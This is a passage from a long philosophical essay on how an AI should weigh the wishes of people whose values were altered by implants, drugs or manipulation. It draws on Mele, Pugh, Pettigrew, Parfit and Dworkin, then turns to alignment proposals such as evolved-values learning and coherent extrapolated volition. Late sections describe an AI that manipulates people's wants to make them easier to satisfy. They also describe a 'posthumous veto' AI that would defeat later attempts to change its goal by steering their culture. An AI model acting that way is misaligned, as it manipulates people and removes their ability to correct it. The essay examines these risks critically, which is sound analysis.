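2. He was responsible for having those values.
3. Shortly beforehand, without his consent and through no fault of his own, manipulators suddenly and radically changed his values so that the action attracted him.
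4. His new values leave him unable to do otherwise, or else the only values that could lead him to do otherwise also came from the manipulation and are radically unlike the old ones.

Mele's condition rules out one kind of bad history but doesn't require a good one. He doesn't require one because of imaginary beings such as Athena, who springs into existence as an adult with a full set of values and the power to shed any of them. He doesn't claim that Athena is possible, but if she is, he thinks she could be responsible for the first thing she does. His condition also wouldn't rule out the preferences of someone whose embryo a doctor had edited, because the edit overwrote no earlier values.

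Nor does every implanted attitude undermine a person's responsibility for what he does. Another of Mele's characters, Phil, believes on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons implant the opposite belief overnight. In the morning Phil goes to build houses for charity, as he often does, motivated by generous values that the surgery did not change. This time he thinks he deserves some credit, and Mele doubts that most readers could be persuaded that he deserves none.

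Murder is a poor test of deference, since an AI should refuse to help anybody commit it. Consider Lena, who has sailed for twenty years and would never have considered selling her boat. Manipulators replace her love of the sea with a love of chess, and she tells her AI to sell the boat and book chess lessons. If Mele's condition carried over to deference, the AI should ignore both instructions. Ignoring the one about the boat seems right, at least for a while, because she may not be able to buy it back. But refusing to book the chess lessons would leave Lena bored for the sake of a passion she no longer has. Granting a wish can do somebody good even if she isn't responsible for having it.

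### Coherence over time

Pugh and his colleagues try to say when a large change in a person's values is the person's own. They draw on essentialists, who hold that people discover a true self that already exists, and existentialists, who hold that people create it by choosing. Pugh and his colleagues think the true self consists of a person's values and rational beliefs, to the extent that these fit together. They take valuing something to mean believing it is good and therefore seeing reasons to pursue it. They consider a change authentic if the person can make sense of it using values she already held and keeps throughout the change.

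Their example is Scrooge, the miser in *A Christmas Carol*. The ghosts show him that he will die alone and despised. This persuades him only because he already disliked the idea of dying that way, so his new generosity comes from something he valued before. They compare this to Neurath's raft, which sailors must rebuild at sea while standing on the planks they have not yet replaced. A person may likewise replace all her values over a lifetime, but not all at once.

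A device or drug can meet this standard. Some patients feel alienated from the better mood that Prozac gives them, perhaps because it doesn't relieve their apathy or feelings of worthlessness. Others say it lets them find their true selves. If a patient agreed to treatment with an electrode because she wanted to change, Pugh and colleagues think she can understand the result through that earlier wish, even if she has no idea how the electrode works.

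Pugh and colleagues worry more about changes to a person's values than about changes to other traits. The 70-year-old man disliked his new urges, so he could still weigh them against the relief the stimulator gave him. Some patients become apathetic after the same operation, and one of them might ask to continue treatment only because he no longer cares about its effects, including the apathy. Pugh and colleagues would give that request much less weight, especially if he says something different with the stimulator off. An AI could likewise be most careful with modifications that change the values a person would use to judge them.

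Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill hold a rival, synchronic view, on which authenticity depends on what a person is like at a given moment and not on her past. They point to someone who has long had severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. More obsessions would fit her life story, but she might be more truly herself without them. Pugh and colleagues can agree, because she may always have considered her compulsions bad. They add that a successful academic, by contrast, might value being obsessive about detail.

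Alexandre Erler and Tony Hope object to views like Frankfurt's on practical grounds. A woman who cannot tell which of her desires are really hers needs to know before she commits to any of them, so it does not help to tell her that whichever ones she wholeheartedly commits to will be authentic. Pugh and colleagues think this objection also weakens the synchronic view, which can judge a person's present values only by those same values. Their own account lets the woman investigate whether her present judgement developed from her earlier ones through changes that made sense to her.

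These views differ sharply on anorexia. Some patients regard the illness as foreign to their real self, and others as part of who they are. Suppose an AI plans meals for a woman who wants to keep her weight dangerously low. Jacinta Tan and colleagues would call her wish a "pathological value" and therefore inauthentic, whatever she thinks of it. Pugh and colleagues reject that approach because it lets clinicians decide what counts as the patient's own mind. They would ask for her reasons and check whether they have any basis in reality and how well they fit her long-standing values. They accept that someone with chronic anorexia might pass this test, because she may have built a coherent character around the illness over many years.

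The hardest cases are patients who seem to have two coherent selves, one that wants to recover and one that does not. Nyholm and O'Neill would favour the self whose values people commonly recognise as reasonable, which would give an AI a clear answer. Pugh and colleagues reply that other people's values are a strange measure of who somebody is, and that doctors could use them to impose their own idea of what is good for a patient in the name of her autonomy. But they concede that they have no easy answer either, since any value the patient used to choose between the selves would already belong to one of them.

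An AI can protect her without settling this question. It can decline to plan a starvation diet because the diet would seriously harm her, or because she lacks the capacity to make this decision. Giving either reason would be more candid than telling her that the wish was never hers.

### One implant, four histories

The theories are easiest to compare on a single case. Omar has always spent his spare money on travel. An implant makes him want to save it, and his AI must decide how to use this month's spare money. He may have chosen the implant, or his brother may have had it fitted secretly during another operation. In either case, he may endorse his new wish to save, or feel it but reject it.

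| | Wanting to want | Learning the history | Implanted values | Coherence over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen, endorsed | Save | Save, if he accepts how the wish arose | Save | Save |
| Chosen, disowned | Don't save | Don't save | Don't save, if he can't shed the wish | Don't save, if his objection fits his lasting values |
| Imposed, endorsed | Save | Tell him, then save if he still accepts the wish | Don't save, if the change was sudden and radical | Save only if his approval fits his earlier values |
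| Imposed, disowned | Don't save | Don't save | Don't save, if he can't shed the wish | Don't save, if his objection fits his lasting values |

Mele's four-part condition does not cover the cases in which Omar disowns the wish, because he either consented to the change by choosing the implant or, if his brother imposed it, kept enough of his old values to object. The table therefore relies on a further idea of Mele's, which *Beyond History* summarises. To be fully autonomous, a person must also be autonomous in continuing to hold an attitude and in how much it influences his behaviour.

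The theories broadly agree about three of the four cases. They also improve on equal counting when Omar disowns the wish, because he then has two conflicting current preferences and equal counting gives the AI no way to choose between them.

They disagree about the case where Omar never agreed to the implant but is glad to have it. For Frankfurt, his gladness is enough for the wish to count. Christman would want Omar to know what his brother did. For Pugh and colleagues, it matters whether Omar had always admired thrifty people and wished he were one, or had despised them until the operation. Mele's condition would count against the wish if the change was radical enough, even if Omar heard the whole story and thanked his brother.

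Some of these answers are easy to combine. The AI can tell Omar about the implant, put the money in an account he can empty at any time, and ask him again in a month. Combining them would be harder if he wanted to sign a thirty-year contract.

### Whether anybody's values have a clean history

People who favor counting all preferences equally will repeat that unchosen influences shape almost everyone's preferences. Omar's love of travel may itself have come from childhood holidays or an airline's advertisements.

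None of these theories requires preferences to have a flawless history. Christman's test allows unchosen values that the person would accept on learning about them, and Mele's condition excludes only one rather unusual kind of past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes basic autonomy, the minimum needed to speak for oneself, from an ideal that very few people may reach. Any plausible account of basic autonomy has to include most adults, because people who lack it become open to paternalism. An AI that deferred only to people with ideal autonomy would make decisions for nearly everyone.

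A harder version of the objection is that we need to explain why implants and brainwashing count as distortions and childhood does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), a theory that only lists the influences that pervert a person's reasoning is incomplete until it explains why they belong on the list. Philosophers agree on the clear cases but not on the explanation. Incompatibilists think that any cause beyond our control undermines self-government if it determines what we do, and that mind control is just an especially obvious example.

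Michael McKenna applies the point to small children. He argues that the values they start with are a matter of pure luck, so how they got them cannot affect whether they are slightly responsible when they first act on them. Mele replies with the case of Mickey, a nice little boy whom manipulators make nasty overnight. It seems unfair to blame Mickey for being unkind the next morning, partly because before the manipulation he had begun to adjust his behaviour in response to its consequences. If Mele is right, even a child can play a modest part in forming his values, and an overnight implant prevents him from doing so. This gives a designer a reason to treat schooling and implants differently, though some schooling also gives a child very little part in forming his values.

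Christman raises a different difficulty, that reflection can mislead. In Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, Jude loves his cousin Sue but is still married to his estranged wife. Influenced by his Christian upbringing, he tells himself that he feels only a friend's concern for her. An AI that asked Jude which feelings were really his would have got the wrong answer. Reflecting on an attachment can also damage it. Christman imagines a woman who announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering her commitment to her partner. Even if she has decided to stay, the partner may be deeply shaken. An AI that kept asking people where their attachments came from might weaken some of those attachments.

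So an AI would do better to use these tests rarely. Quante argues that theories of autonomy should have a "default-and-challenge" structure, in which a person counts as autonomous unless there is a specific reason for doubt. English law similarly presumes capacity. The presumption helps modified humans only if the modification alone does not defeat it. Signs of secret interference, or a sudden reversal of values the person had held for years, would be better grounds for a challenge.

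### How steady unmodified people are

To recognise a suspicious reversal, an AI needs to know how often people ordinarily reverse themselves. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to five sessions, usually about two days apart. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them. Of the 1,410 participants, the researchers analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

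On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated pair about 6 to 20 percent of the time. They changed their answers more often on pairs they found difficult. The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to estimate how much weight they gave each feature. Models of the same person matched less closely when the sessions were further apart, though the trend was weak.

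The researchers split participants at the midpoint on two measures, the steadiness of their answers and the steadiness of their models. The 147 who were steady on both tended to rely more and more on the feature they cared about most. The 153 who were unsteady on both kept changing how much each feature mattered to them. AI systems trained to predict people's choices had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher for this unsteady group, depending on the method.

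Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI should follow "legitimate" changes, such as those that come from more experience and reflection, and ignore "illegitimate" ones that come from tiredness or lapses of attention. The two are hard to tell apart in their own data. Participants who came to rely on fewer features may have been getting tired or working out what they really cared about, and both explanations predict the same choices. The researchers conclude that an AI would need to learn people's reasons as well as their choices. Pugh and colleagues would also ask a patient for reasons.

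The figures are relevant to the proposal to ask patients like Ruth the same question with the stimulator on and off. If people with no implant change one in five of their answers to a hard question within days, a single difference between Ruth's two answers is weak evidence that the device changed her answer. Her doctors would learn more by asking several times in each state. Her rate may differ from the participants', since they were judging imaginary strangers and she is deciding about her own cancer.

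Ordinary unsteadiness of this kind is also much milder than what happens to Mele's victims or to Omar. An AI could attribute a few changed answers to tiredness, but not a lifelong spender's sudden devotion to saving. Asking Omar for his reasons might not help, because an implant that can change his values could also supply him with good reasons for them. The AI would then have to compare his new reasons with a record of his values before the operation. The more weight it gives that record, the more his earlier values determine which of his later wishes count.

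## Giving earlier or unmodified humans the last word

Omar's AI could go further and let the record of his earlier values decide. If he despised saving before the implant, the AI would keep booking trips, whatever he says now. An AI can apply this idea to one person, letting their values before a change bind them afterward, or to the whole species, letting unmodified humanity limit what modified people may ask for. Both versions need a justification for giving authority to whoever came first.

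### Orders given in advance

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he has his sailors tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs to be released. In a psychiatric "Ulysses contract", a patient with bipolar disorder, for example, authorises her doctors while she is well to treat her in a later episode even if she then refuses. Dutch law has provided for such arrangements since 2008. The man who tells his AI on Monday to block all large transfers, and then on Friday, when he is manic, orders it to lift the block, has made this kind of contract with his AI.

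In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) uses a small temptation to show why it can be rational to restrict one's own future choices. Before he logs on to social media, he would most like to spend five minutes there, would next prefer to stay off it, and would least like to spend thirty minutes. Once he logs on, he will want the thirty minutes, and afterwards he will regret them. If he can foresee this but not prevent it, he should stay off. But if he can first install an app that logs him off after five minutes, he can have the five minutes he most wanted, minus the cost of the app.

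The app looks reasonable because the user's preferences before and after the temptation agree. Monday's order looks reasonable for the same reason, provided the man will be lucid again. That reason doesn't apply to a permanent change. If Omar's implant stays in, no later version of him will approve of the AI having ignored him.

Some decision theorists recommend "resolute choice", which means adopting the plan that best serves your present preferences and then following it exactly. Pettigrew objects that under this rule, once someone could adopt a plan for her whole life, she could never rationally act on a new preference. He doubts that "the dead hand of the past" should have so much control. He also points out that many theorists think you reduce people's autonomy when you remove an option they would have taken. If autonomy belongs to the self who exists at a given time, a man who gives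 an order that binds his later self makes that later self less autonomous. If it belongs to the whole person, giving the order may be how he runs his own life. Pettigrew leaves this problem unsolved.

### Margo's earlier wishes

The best-known defence of the earlier self concerns dementia. Andrew Firlik, then a medical student, described a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom he called Margo. She read mysteries without keeping her place in the book, and he thought her one of the happiest people he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asks what doctors should do if Margo had signed a document years earlier, while competent, refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she developed after becoming demented. Suppose she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

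Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what a person believes makes her life good as a whole. Margo still has experiential interests, but Dworkin thinks she can no longer form opinions about her life as a whole, so her earlier opinions still stand. He calls her right to have them respected "precedent autonomy". He allows that doctors might have other reasons to treat her, perhaps because they could not bear to let such a cheerful patient die, but treating her would still override her autonomy.

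Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied in 1995 that doctors should give priority to the patient in front of them. The woman who signed the document may have been wrong about what dementia would be like for her, and she can no longer revise her decision based on what it is actually like. Dresser also doubts that most people care as much as Dworkin supposes about giving their lives a consistent story.

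The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska questioned Dworkin's description of the patients, arguing in 1999 that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things, which is more than wanting them. Someone who values an activity thinks it is worth doing and would regard losing interest in it as a mistake. A patient can have such convictions without remembering her life as a whole or knowing how to act on them. Jaworska thinks carers should then work out how the patient can live by her current values and help her do so.

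This dispute has limited relevance to modified humans, because Dworkin's argument depends on Margo having lost the capacity to decide for herself. He accepts that a new decision made with capacity replaces an old one. Ruth has capacity whether her stimulator is on or off. Mara, whose drug lets her concentrate for ten hours, may be better at thinking about her life as a whole than she was before. Precedent autonomy applies only when a modification has taken away the ability to make the decision, so it gives an AI no reason to hold either of them to earlier wishes.

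### The nobleman's promise

The Russian nobleman in Derek Parfit's story keeps that ability. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, retells the story with a young socialist count, Pyotr, who expects to inherit large estates. Pyotr signs a document that will give the land to the peasants when his father dies. Only his wife, Anna, can void it, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to. Pyotr grows conservative with age, and after his father dies he asks Anna to void the document.

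Parfit thinks Anna should refuse. Ordinarily the person who received a promise can release the other from it. The older Pyotr cannot, in Parfit's view, because in an ethically important sense he is no longer the man Anna made the promise to. Parfit bases this on the claim, in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), that personal identity consists in psychological and physical continuity, which comes in degrees. When memories, beliefs and values have changed enough, we may regard the later self almost as somebody else.

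An AI that received Omar's instructions before his operation would be in Anna's position. But the same claim about identity also weakens the earlier self's authority. Parfit concludes that people are less strongly bound by their past commitments when they have little connection to the self who made them. And if the older Pyotr is nearly another person, it is unclear what right the young Pyotr had to give away the older man's inheritance. The earlier self's instructions should prevail only if the two selves are distinct enough that the later one cannot cancel them, yet connected enough that the earlier one was entitled to give them. Some cases may meet both conditions, but the range is narrow.

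Doctors who work with brain stimulation have resisted the idea that it turns patients into other people. Leentjens and colleagues distinguish numerical identity, which stimulation does not change, from narrative identity, meaning a person's values, social roles, habits and understanding of their own life. Nearly everyone has to revise their narrative identity, for instance after a divorce or the death of a partner. Leentjens and colleagues think the important question is whether the patient finds the change disruptive or liberating.

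### A contract to become manic

The Dutch patient made an unusual Ulysses contract. While lucid, he chose mania for as long as he needed the stimulation to be able to move, whereas Ulysses had himself tied up to get safely past a period of madness.

Suppose he then demands to leave the ward. On Dworkin's view, the staff can refuse because he made his earlier choice with capacity and has since lost it. Dresser would ask how he is doing on the ward. Jaworska would ask whether he still values anything. If he does, as a manic person with poor judgement about money might well, she would want the staff to help him pursue it safely.

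Because his stimulation is reversible, unlike Margo's dementia, the doctors could lower it once or twice a year and ask whether he stands by his decision. This would answer Dresser's complaint, since the patient would be revising the contract with some experience of what it involves, to the extent that he remembers it. But he could not arrange this himself. Leentjens and colleagues observe that patients can stop taking a drug whenever they like but largely depend on a doctor to set their stimulator. A contract of this kind therefore needs someone else to lower the stimulation periodically, and an AI that manages the patient's affairs could at least send reminders when a review is due.

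### Weighing selves against one another

Pettigrew rejects the assumption that one self must win. He came to the subject while deciding whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood would probably change what he valued. His answer is to treat a person as a group whose members are that person's past, present and future selves. Each self has a utility function, and the person should act on a weighted average of them. If u₁ to uₙ are the utilities that the selves assign to an option a, and w₁ to wₙ are weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, then the value of a is

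U(a) = w₁u₁(a) + w₂u₂(a) + … + wₙuₙ(a).

When the outcome is uncertain, the person calculates this sum for each way things might go, including each way her values might develop, and averages the results, weighted by how probable she now thinks each possibility is. Pettigrew uses only her present beliefs for the probabilities because they should already reflect what she learned in the past. Values don't accumulate like that, so he thinks her other selves would have a complaint if she used only her present values.

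His example is Aneri, who can become a conservation officer or a police officer. She values conformity only slightly more than directing her own work, and she would dislike police work as she is now. But studies suggest that police training makes people more conformist, so she would probably grow to love it:

| | Past Aneri | Present Aneri | Future Aneri in that job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation officer | 6 | 6 | 6 |
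| Police officer | 2 | 2 | 18 |

Conservation scores 6 whatever the weights. Suppose Aneri gives her past self a weight of 0.2, her present self 0.6 and her future self 0.2. Police work then scores 0.4 + 1.2 + 3.6 = 5.2, so she should choose conservation. If she moves 0.1 of the weight from her present self to her future self, police work scores 0.4 + 1.0 + 5.4 = 6.8, so she should choose police work. Police work scores higher whenever the future self's weight is above 0.25. The arithmetic would be the same if an implant, rather than police training, changed her.

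With equal weights, police work would score about 7.3. Pettigrew objects that equal weights often favour whatever will make people content with what they get, as they do here. With the same numbers, someone who could reduce the oppression in her society might do better by coming to approve of it instead. He suggests giving less weight to selves whose relevant values are further from the present self's. An implant that made Aneri hugely enthusiastic would then also reduce the weight of her enthusiastic self, but this protects her only if the weight falls fast enough to offset the enthusiasm.

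Past selves can have a claim too. Pettigrew compares them to a grandmother who gave up her own interests to educate her granddaughter and hoped she would go to university. The granddaughter could reasonably give that hope some weight after her grandmother's death, and he argues that people who benefit from their past selves' sacrifices sometimes owe it to those selves to give some weight to what they wanted. Suppose Lena, whose manipulators replaced her love of sailing with a love of chess, had gone without holidays for years to pay for her boat. Her AI would then have a further reason not to sell the boat at once, though this would not give her earlier self a veto over the sale.

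Some apparent changes of value may not be changes at all. Pettigrew imagines Bill, a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. He also imagines Brenda, an atheist who is converted by a Michelangelo sculpture and is dying after a car accident a few days later. He thinks Brenda may call for a priest because her values really have changed, but that Bill's values are the same and fear is interfering with how they usually guide his actions. A manic man's spending might be like either request. If mania is only interfering with his actions in this way, the spending would not be given a weight of its own.

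Pettigrew admits that the method's result can depend on how finely someone describes the options. In his example of adopting a girl called Sophie, adoption scores 2 and staying childless scores 1 if he describes the outcome of adoption only as becoming her parent. If he distinguishes between Sophie turning out introverted and turning out extroverted, adoption scores 0 and staying childless scores 1. His remedy is to describe the options in enough detail to include everything that any of his selves will ever care about. An AI would find that hard to do for a person whose future modifications nobody has invented yet.

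The larger difficulty for a designer, though, is deciding who sets the weights. Pettigrew finds few rational constraints on them and mostly offers considerations for people choosing their own. If the manic man may choose his weights on Friday, he can give Monday's self almost none, but if the AI uses the weights he chose on Monday, his earlier self still has the last word by having set them. Weighting helps most when the selves nearly agree. The Dutch patient's lucid self preferred the ward, and if his manic self was content there too, the ward would have been the choice under almost any weights.

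### An AI that follows what it can change

A whole society can also change what it wants, but there is no equivalent of the doctor who can turn down a patient's stimulator. An independent alignment researcher at Meridian in Cambridge, England, who writes online as RogerDearnaley, based an argument on this in 2023 and renewed it in February 2026. He imagines that people have built a superintelligent AI that wants whatever humans want and keeps studying them to find out what that is, an approach called value learning.

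The AI's own actions will affect what humans want, just as schools, advertisers and religions do, so an AI that follows human preferences can also change them. RogerDearnaley points out that an intelligent agent's tendency to protect its own goals does not prevent this. By the standard argument, such an agent resists changes to its goals because, judged by its present goals, they would look like a loss. But an AI that makes people want something new, and then provides it, has kept the goal of giving people what they want. It might even have a motive to make their wants simpler and easier to satisfy, a danger that arises whenever an AI can change the people it serves.

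So far, biology has limited this feedback loop. Culture can change people's values a great deal, but each generation is born with roughly the same appetites, attachments and sense of fairness, which counteract some of that change. Gene editing could alter these traits permanently, and implants could produce desires that no upbringing could. RogerDearnaley expects that within a century of superintelligence it would be technically possible to make a person care about little except making paperclips.

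He worries that people will reach that outcome without anyone choosing it, by approving a long series of modest changes. After each change, the AI would realign itself to the slightly different people who result, and they would then approve the next one. Because their values could change in so many directions, with nothing to pull them back, they could drift away permanently. In 2026 he put the chance of humanity losing everything we would recognise as human values in this way at roughly 50 percent, a personal guess about a process that nobody has modelled.

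Readers objected that a truly aligned AI would foresee this and prevent it, or that sensible people would never alter their most basic goals. RogerDearnaley answered the second objection with evidence that people already do. They pay hundreds of dollars a month for drugs that reduce their appetite, and many religious believers want to want different things. The first objection is stronger, but it works only if the AI follows something besides the wishes of whoever is alive at the time, and the objectors would have to say what that is.

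### What evolved-values learning would count

RogerDearnaley's own suggestion, which he calls tentative, is "evolved-values learning". The AI's permanent goal would be to serve the values of an evolved species able to think at a human level, under these rules:

1. The AI follows people's current values, including those they get from their culture.
2. It discounts values that come from damage, such as addiction, trauma or systematic deception.
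3. It counts a change of values made by gene editing only if the edited population could survive with Stone Age technology in some natural environment, at least as well as an evolved species would.
4. It almost never counts a change of values made by an implant.
5. If people's values leave it indifferent between two courses of action, it chooses the one that better suits their evolved instincts.

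When rule 3 or 4 excludes a change, the AI works out what the people concerned would want if they had an acceptable set of genes and no implants. People may still use implants for other purposes. The only exception he considers is a self-reproducing technology that evolves alongside its hosts, as gut bacteria do. He makes the exclusion this broad because, he argues, evolved values roughly track what a species needs to survive, whereas an engineer could make an implant produce any values at all.

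In the first of two examples of his rule on gene editing, he supposes, without claiming to know, that psychopathy is mostly genetic and affects 2 to 4 percent of people. Psychopaths do well while they are rare, because they exploit everyone else. If parents edited the relevant genes out of their children, the trait could evolve again, since the remaining population would be just as easy to exploit. The edit would fail the test, and the AI would have to keep counting what the missing 2 to 4 percent would have wanted. The edit would pass only if people also became so good at spotting and excluding psychopaths that the trait could not return.

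The other example is the human readiness to see enemies in war as less than human. A group that removed this capacity would lose to groups that kept it. RogerDearnaley proposes editing people so that they can dehumanise only a group that has clearly done it first. People with this trait would live in peace with others like them and could still defend themselves, so the trait would spread and displace the old one. The AI would therefore treat the change as legitimate and follow the more peaceful values.

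These rules are less harsh than they sound when applied to present-day patients. Someone whose stimulator relieves severe obsessive-compulsive disorder no longer wants to wash his hands for hours. The AI would have to discount the effects of both the implant and the illness on his wishes, but a healthy version of him without an implant probably wouldn't want to wash for hours either. The AI would disregard the answer Ruth gives with her stimulator on. For the Dutch patient, it would follow his wishes without stimulation rather than his manic ones, as his doctors did.

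The harder question is why surviving in the Stone Age should make a value count. A gene edit that made people more ruthless towards strangers and better at tribal warfare could pass the test, while an implant that made them kinder would fail it. RogerDearnaley has separate criteria for a good society, including a low risk of catastrophe, that might stop an AI from encouraging such ruthlessness. But then those criteria, rather than the fitness test, would determine which changes are good. The test limits how far values can drift, even when a change would be an improvement.

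### Designed persons and human nature

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas offers moral reasons for treating unmodified humanity as special. He argues that people whose parents designed their genes for particular traits may be unable to see themselves as the sole authors of their lives. A teenager can challenge and reject her upbringing, but not a genetic programme fixed before she existed. The design also damages the equality between parent and child, because the child could never make such a decision about the parent. Habermas makes an exception for preventing serious disease, because parents can reasonably assume that the child would agree.

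This is an argument against designing people, and it gives an AI much less reason to discount the wishes of a designed person who already exists. Her parents' design may have made it harder for her to feel like an equal, and an AI that told her that her ambitions don't count would make it harder still.

Francis Fukuyama's argument in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) supports the species version more directly. He holds that human rights and workable political systems depend on a shared human nature, meaning the typical human characteristics that come from genes rather than environment. If biotechnology changed those characteristics, people could lose their basis for recognising one another as equals. An AI anchored to the human genome would protect that basis.

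But human nature also includes a readiness to dehumanise enemies, and few people would want an AI to protect that. Fukuyama could reply that our traits are too entangled for anyone to remove the bad ones safely. That is a good reason for caution but not for a permanent rule, because the need for caution can diminish as people learn more about how the traits are connected.

### Where to put the baseline

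Anyone who gives earlier people the last word has to say how early. For the Dutch patient, that could mean before his illness or only before the implant. For the species, hunter-gatherers are a difficult baseline to use because their cultures vary widely and their members had no opinions about brain implants, though they might seem the most natural choice, since humans evolved for that way of life.

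RogerDearnaley considers several alternatives and objects to each. An AI could try to work out what people would want if AI had never influenced them, but AI has already influenced people too deeply to subtract its effects. Even simple chess programs have changed how people feel about chess. The AI could use the values people held just before superintelligence, which are well documented, but those people had little or no experience of the modifications the AI would be asking them about. It could average over everyone who has ever lived, but only about one in fourteen of them is alive today, and far more lived before modern science. Averaging over a recent period would only slow the drift.

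Each of these baselines would also preserve its own period's mistakes. RogerDearnaley concedes that present values include racism, sexism and the opinions of many people who never had a decent education. If Romans had fixed the values of an AI, it might still be defending slavery. RogerDearnaley tries to avoid this problem by basing the AI's values on evolved instincts and leaving culture free to change. That would let people abandon slavery, but it would protect any prejudice that turned out to be innate until someone found a replacement that passed the fitness test.

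### The posthumous veto

An anchor can hold only if later people cannot remove it, so RogerDearnaley wants to build it into the AI's permanent goal. He acknowledges that if our descendants wanted to remove it, the AI would oppose them and win, probably by steering their culture away from the idea before they decided. He calls this a "posthumous veto". It would also defeat much of the anchor's purpose, since an AI meant to keep human values free of its own influence would have to manage them indefinitely. Habermas's complaint about designers applies too, because one generation would be making an irreversible decision for all later ones, who could not answer back.

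Supporters of a veto reply that without one, approval at every step doesn't guarantee that the first generation would accept the result. Suppose values lay along a line, and each generation accepted any change of up to one unit and rejected anything larger. If each generation moved its children's values one unit in the same direction, it would approve of the change it made, and no one would need to be tricked or forced. But the tenth generation's values would be nine units from the first generation's, far more than the first would have accepted.

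A series of changes can indeed leave a society with values its first generation would reject, but this also happens in ordinary history. Many of our medieval ancestors would be appalled by religious freedom and the equality of women, and few people now think they should have had a veto. Pugh and colleagues hold that a person may end up with entirely new values as long as each change made sense in terms of the values that remained. If that is acceptable for a person, then a society's new values aren't bad just because they are far from its old ones. The first generation should worry instead that something other than good reasons may have moved people at each step, such as fashion, commercial interest or the AI's own convenience.

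A weaker safeguard would fit that worry better than a veto. An AI could delay any heritable or irreversible change to what people want, require approval from more than one generation, and keep some unmodified people available for consultation. It could give earlier values some weight, as Pettigrew does within a single life, without making them always decisive. RogerDearnaley would answer, correctly, that slowing a random walk does not stop it. But a veto is worth its drawbacks only if the first generation can judge the resulting values better than the people who hold them, and some of those people may have modified themselves specifically to judge better.

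## Giving enhanced minds more weight

People who have modified themselves to judge better could ask for extra weight for their views, as well as freedom from an old veto. If Mara's concentration drug lets her follow arguments that her neighbours lose track of halfway through, an AI that serves the whole town could give her views more weight than theirs.

The proposal can rest on any of three claims, which people often confuse: that Mara judges better than her neighbours, that her interests matter more than theirs, or that she is entitled to decide for them. The first can be true without the other two. A doctor, for example, knows more about her patient's illness than he does, but her headaches matter no more than his, and she needs his consent to operate.

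### Mill's competent judges

The idea of consulting better judges has a famous source in John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861). Mill argues that the more valuable of two pleasures is the one that nearly everyone who has experienced both prefers, even when it brings more discontent. He thinks nobody who knew both a human's pleasures and a pig's would agree to become a pig, though a pig, which knows only its own pleasures, might disagree.

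Mara seems to qualify as a judge because she remembers life before the drug, while her neighbours have never taken it. If she prefers an afternoon of unbroken thought to one of television, Mill would count her opinion and not theirs.

Mill knew that some people enjoy poetry when young and later sink into idleness. He answered that they lose the capacity for the higher pleasure before they give it up, so they are no longer choosing between the two. Losing a capacity can also disqualify an enhanced judge. If the drug has left Mara unable to enjoy idle chat, she is comparing a pleasure she has now with one she only remembers. Doctors can switch Ruth's stimulator on and off, so she comes closer to having both capacities, but she leans towards one operation when it is on and another when it is off.

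Mill's test also applies only to things the judges have tried. A powerful AI would have to choose among futures nobody has lived in, so a designer who likes Mill's idea has to imagine better judges.

### What people would want if they knew more

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is an attempt to do this for all of humanity. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces it with the example of a man named Fred, who must choose between two boxes. Fred wants the diamond in one of them and guesses that it is in box A, but it is in box B. His decision is box A, but his "volition" is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was, so just giving him box A would not help him.

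Most questions need more than one missing fact, so CEV improves the people it consults in several ways:

- **Knew more.** The AI works out what people would want if they had the relevant facts.
- **Thought faster.** Someone plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but with another week's thought would find and prefer a simpler way. Yudkowsky includes thinking smarter here, even with more neurons.
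- **Were more the people we wished we were.** Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, but he really just hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and with less hatred he would be horrified by his plan. The AI leaves the killing out of his volition.
- **Had grown up farther together.** The AI models how people would influence one another, since nobody's values develop in a padded cell.

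The other clauses describe how the AI combines the results. It acts where people's improved wishes agree, and leaves options open where it cannot predict them. A strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 percent. People's improved selves also help decide which of their desires the AI should take into account.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) gives nobody extra influence for being more intelligent. Yudkowsky holds that even the programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and the same principle would apply to Mara, at least if she doesn't copy herself by uploading. CEV gives authority to hypothetical enhanced versions of everybody.

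Real enhancement would still matter. Yudkowsky expects people's decisions to come closer to their volitions as they grow wiser and better informed, until they could vote directly. If the drug has already made Mara more like the person the AI would otherwise have to imagine, the AI can take more of her wishes at face value. But it would be taking her word only about her own volition, and her neighbours' volitions would count as much as before.

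### How far an improved self may speak for the present one

The more the AI improves Fred, the less the result may resemble him. Yudkowsky calls this gap "distance" and measures it by how hard it would be to explain the improved Fred's wish to the present Fred, and how secure each step of the reasoning is. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the wish seemed obvious. At a long distance, he would find it incomprehensible.

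Three things weaken an improved wish, namely distance, "spread" and "muddle". Spread is high when the AI cannot predict what the person would want. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when somebody would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not offered one.

All three should weaken a command more quickly than a warning. Yudkowsky imagines an 80 percent chance that our remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. Following a command pushes people into one particular future that they cannot evaluate, while heeding a warning rules out only one.

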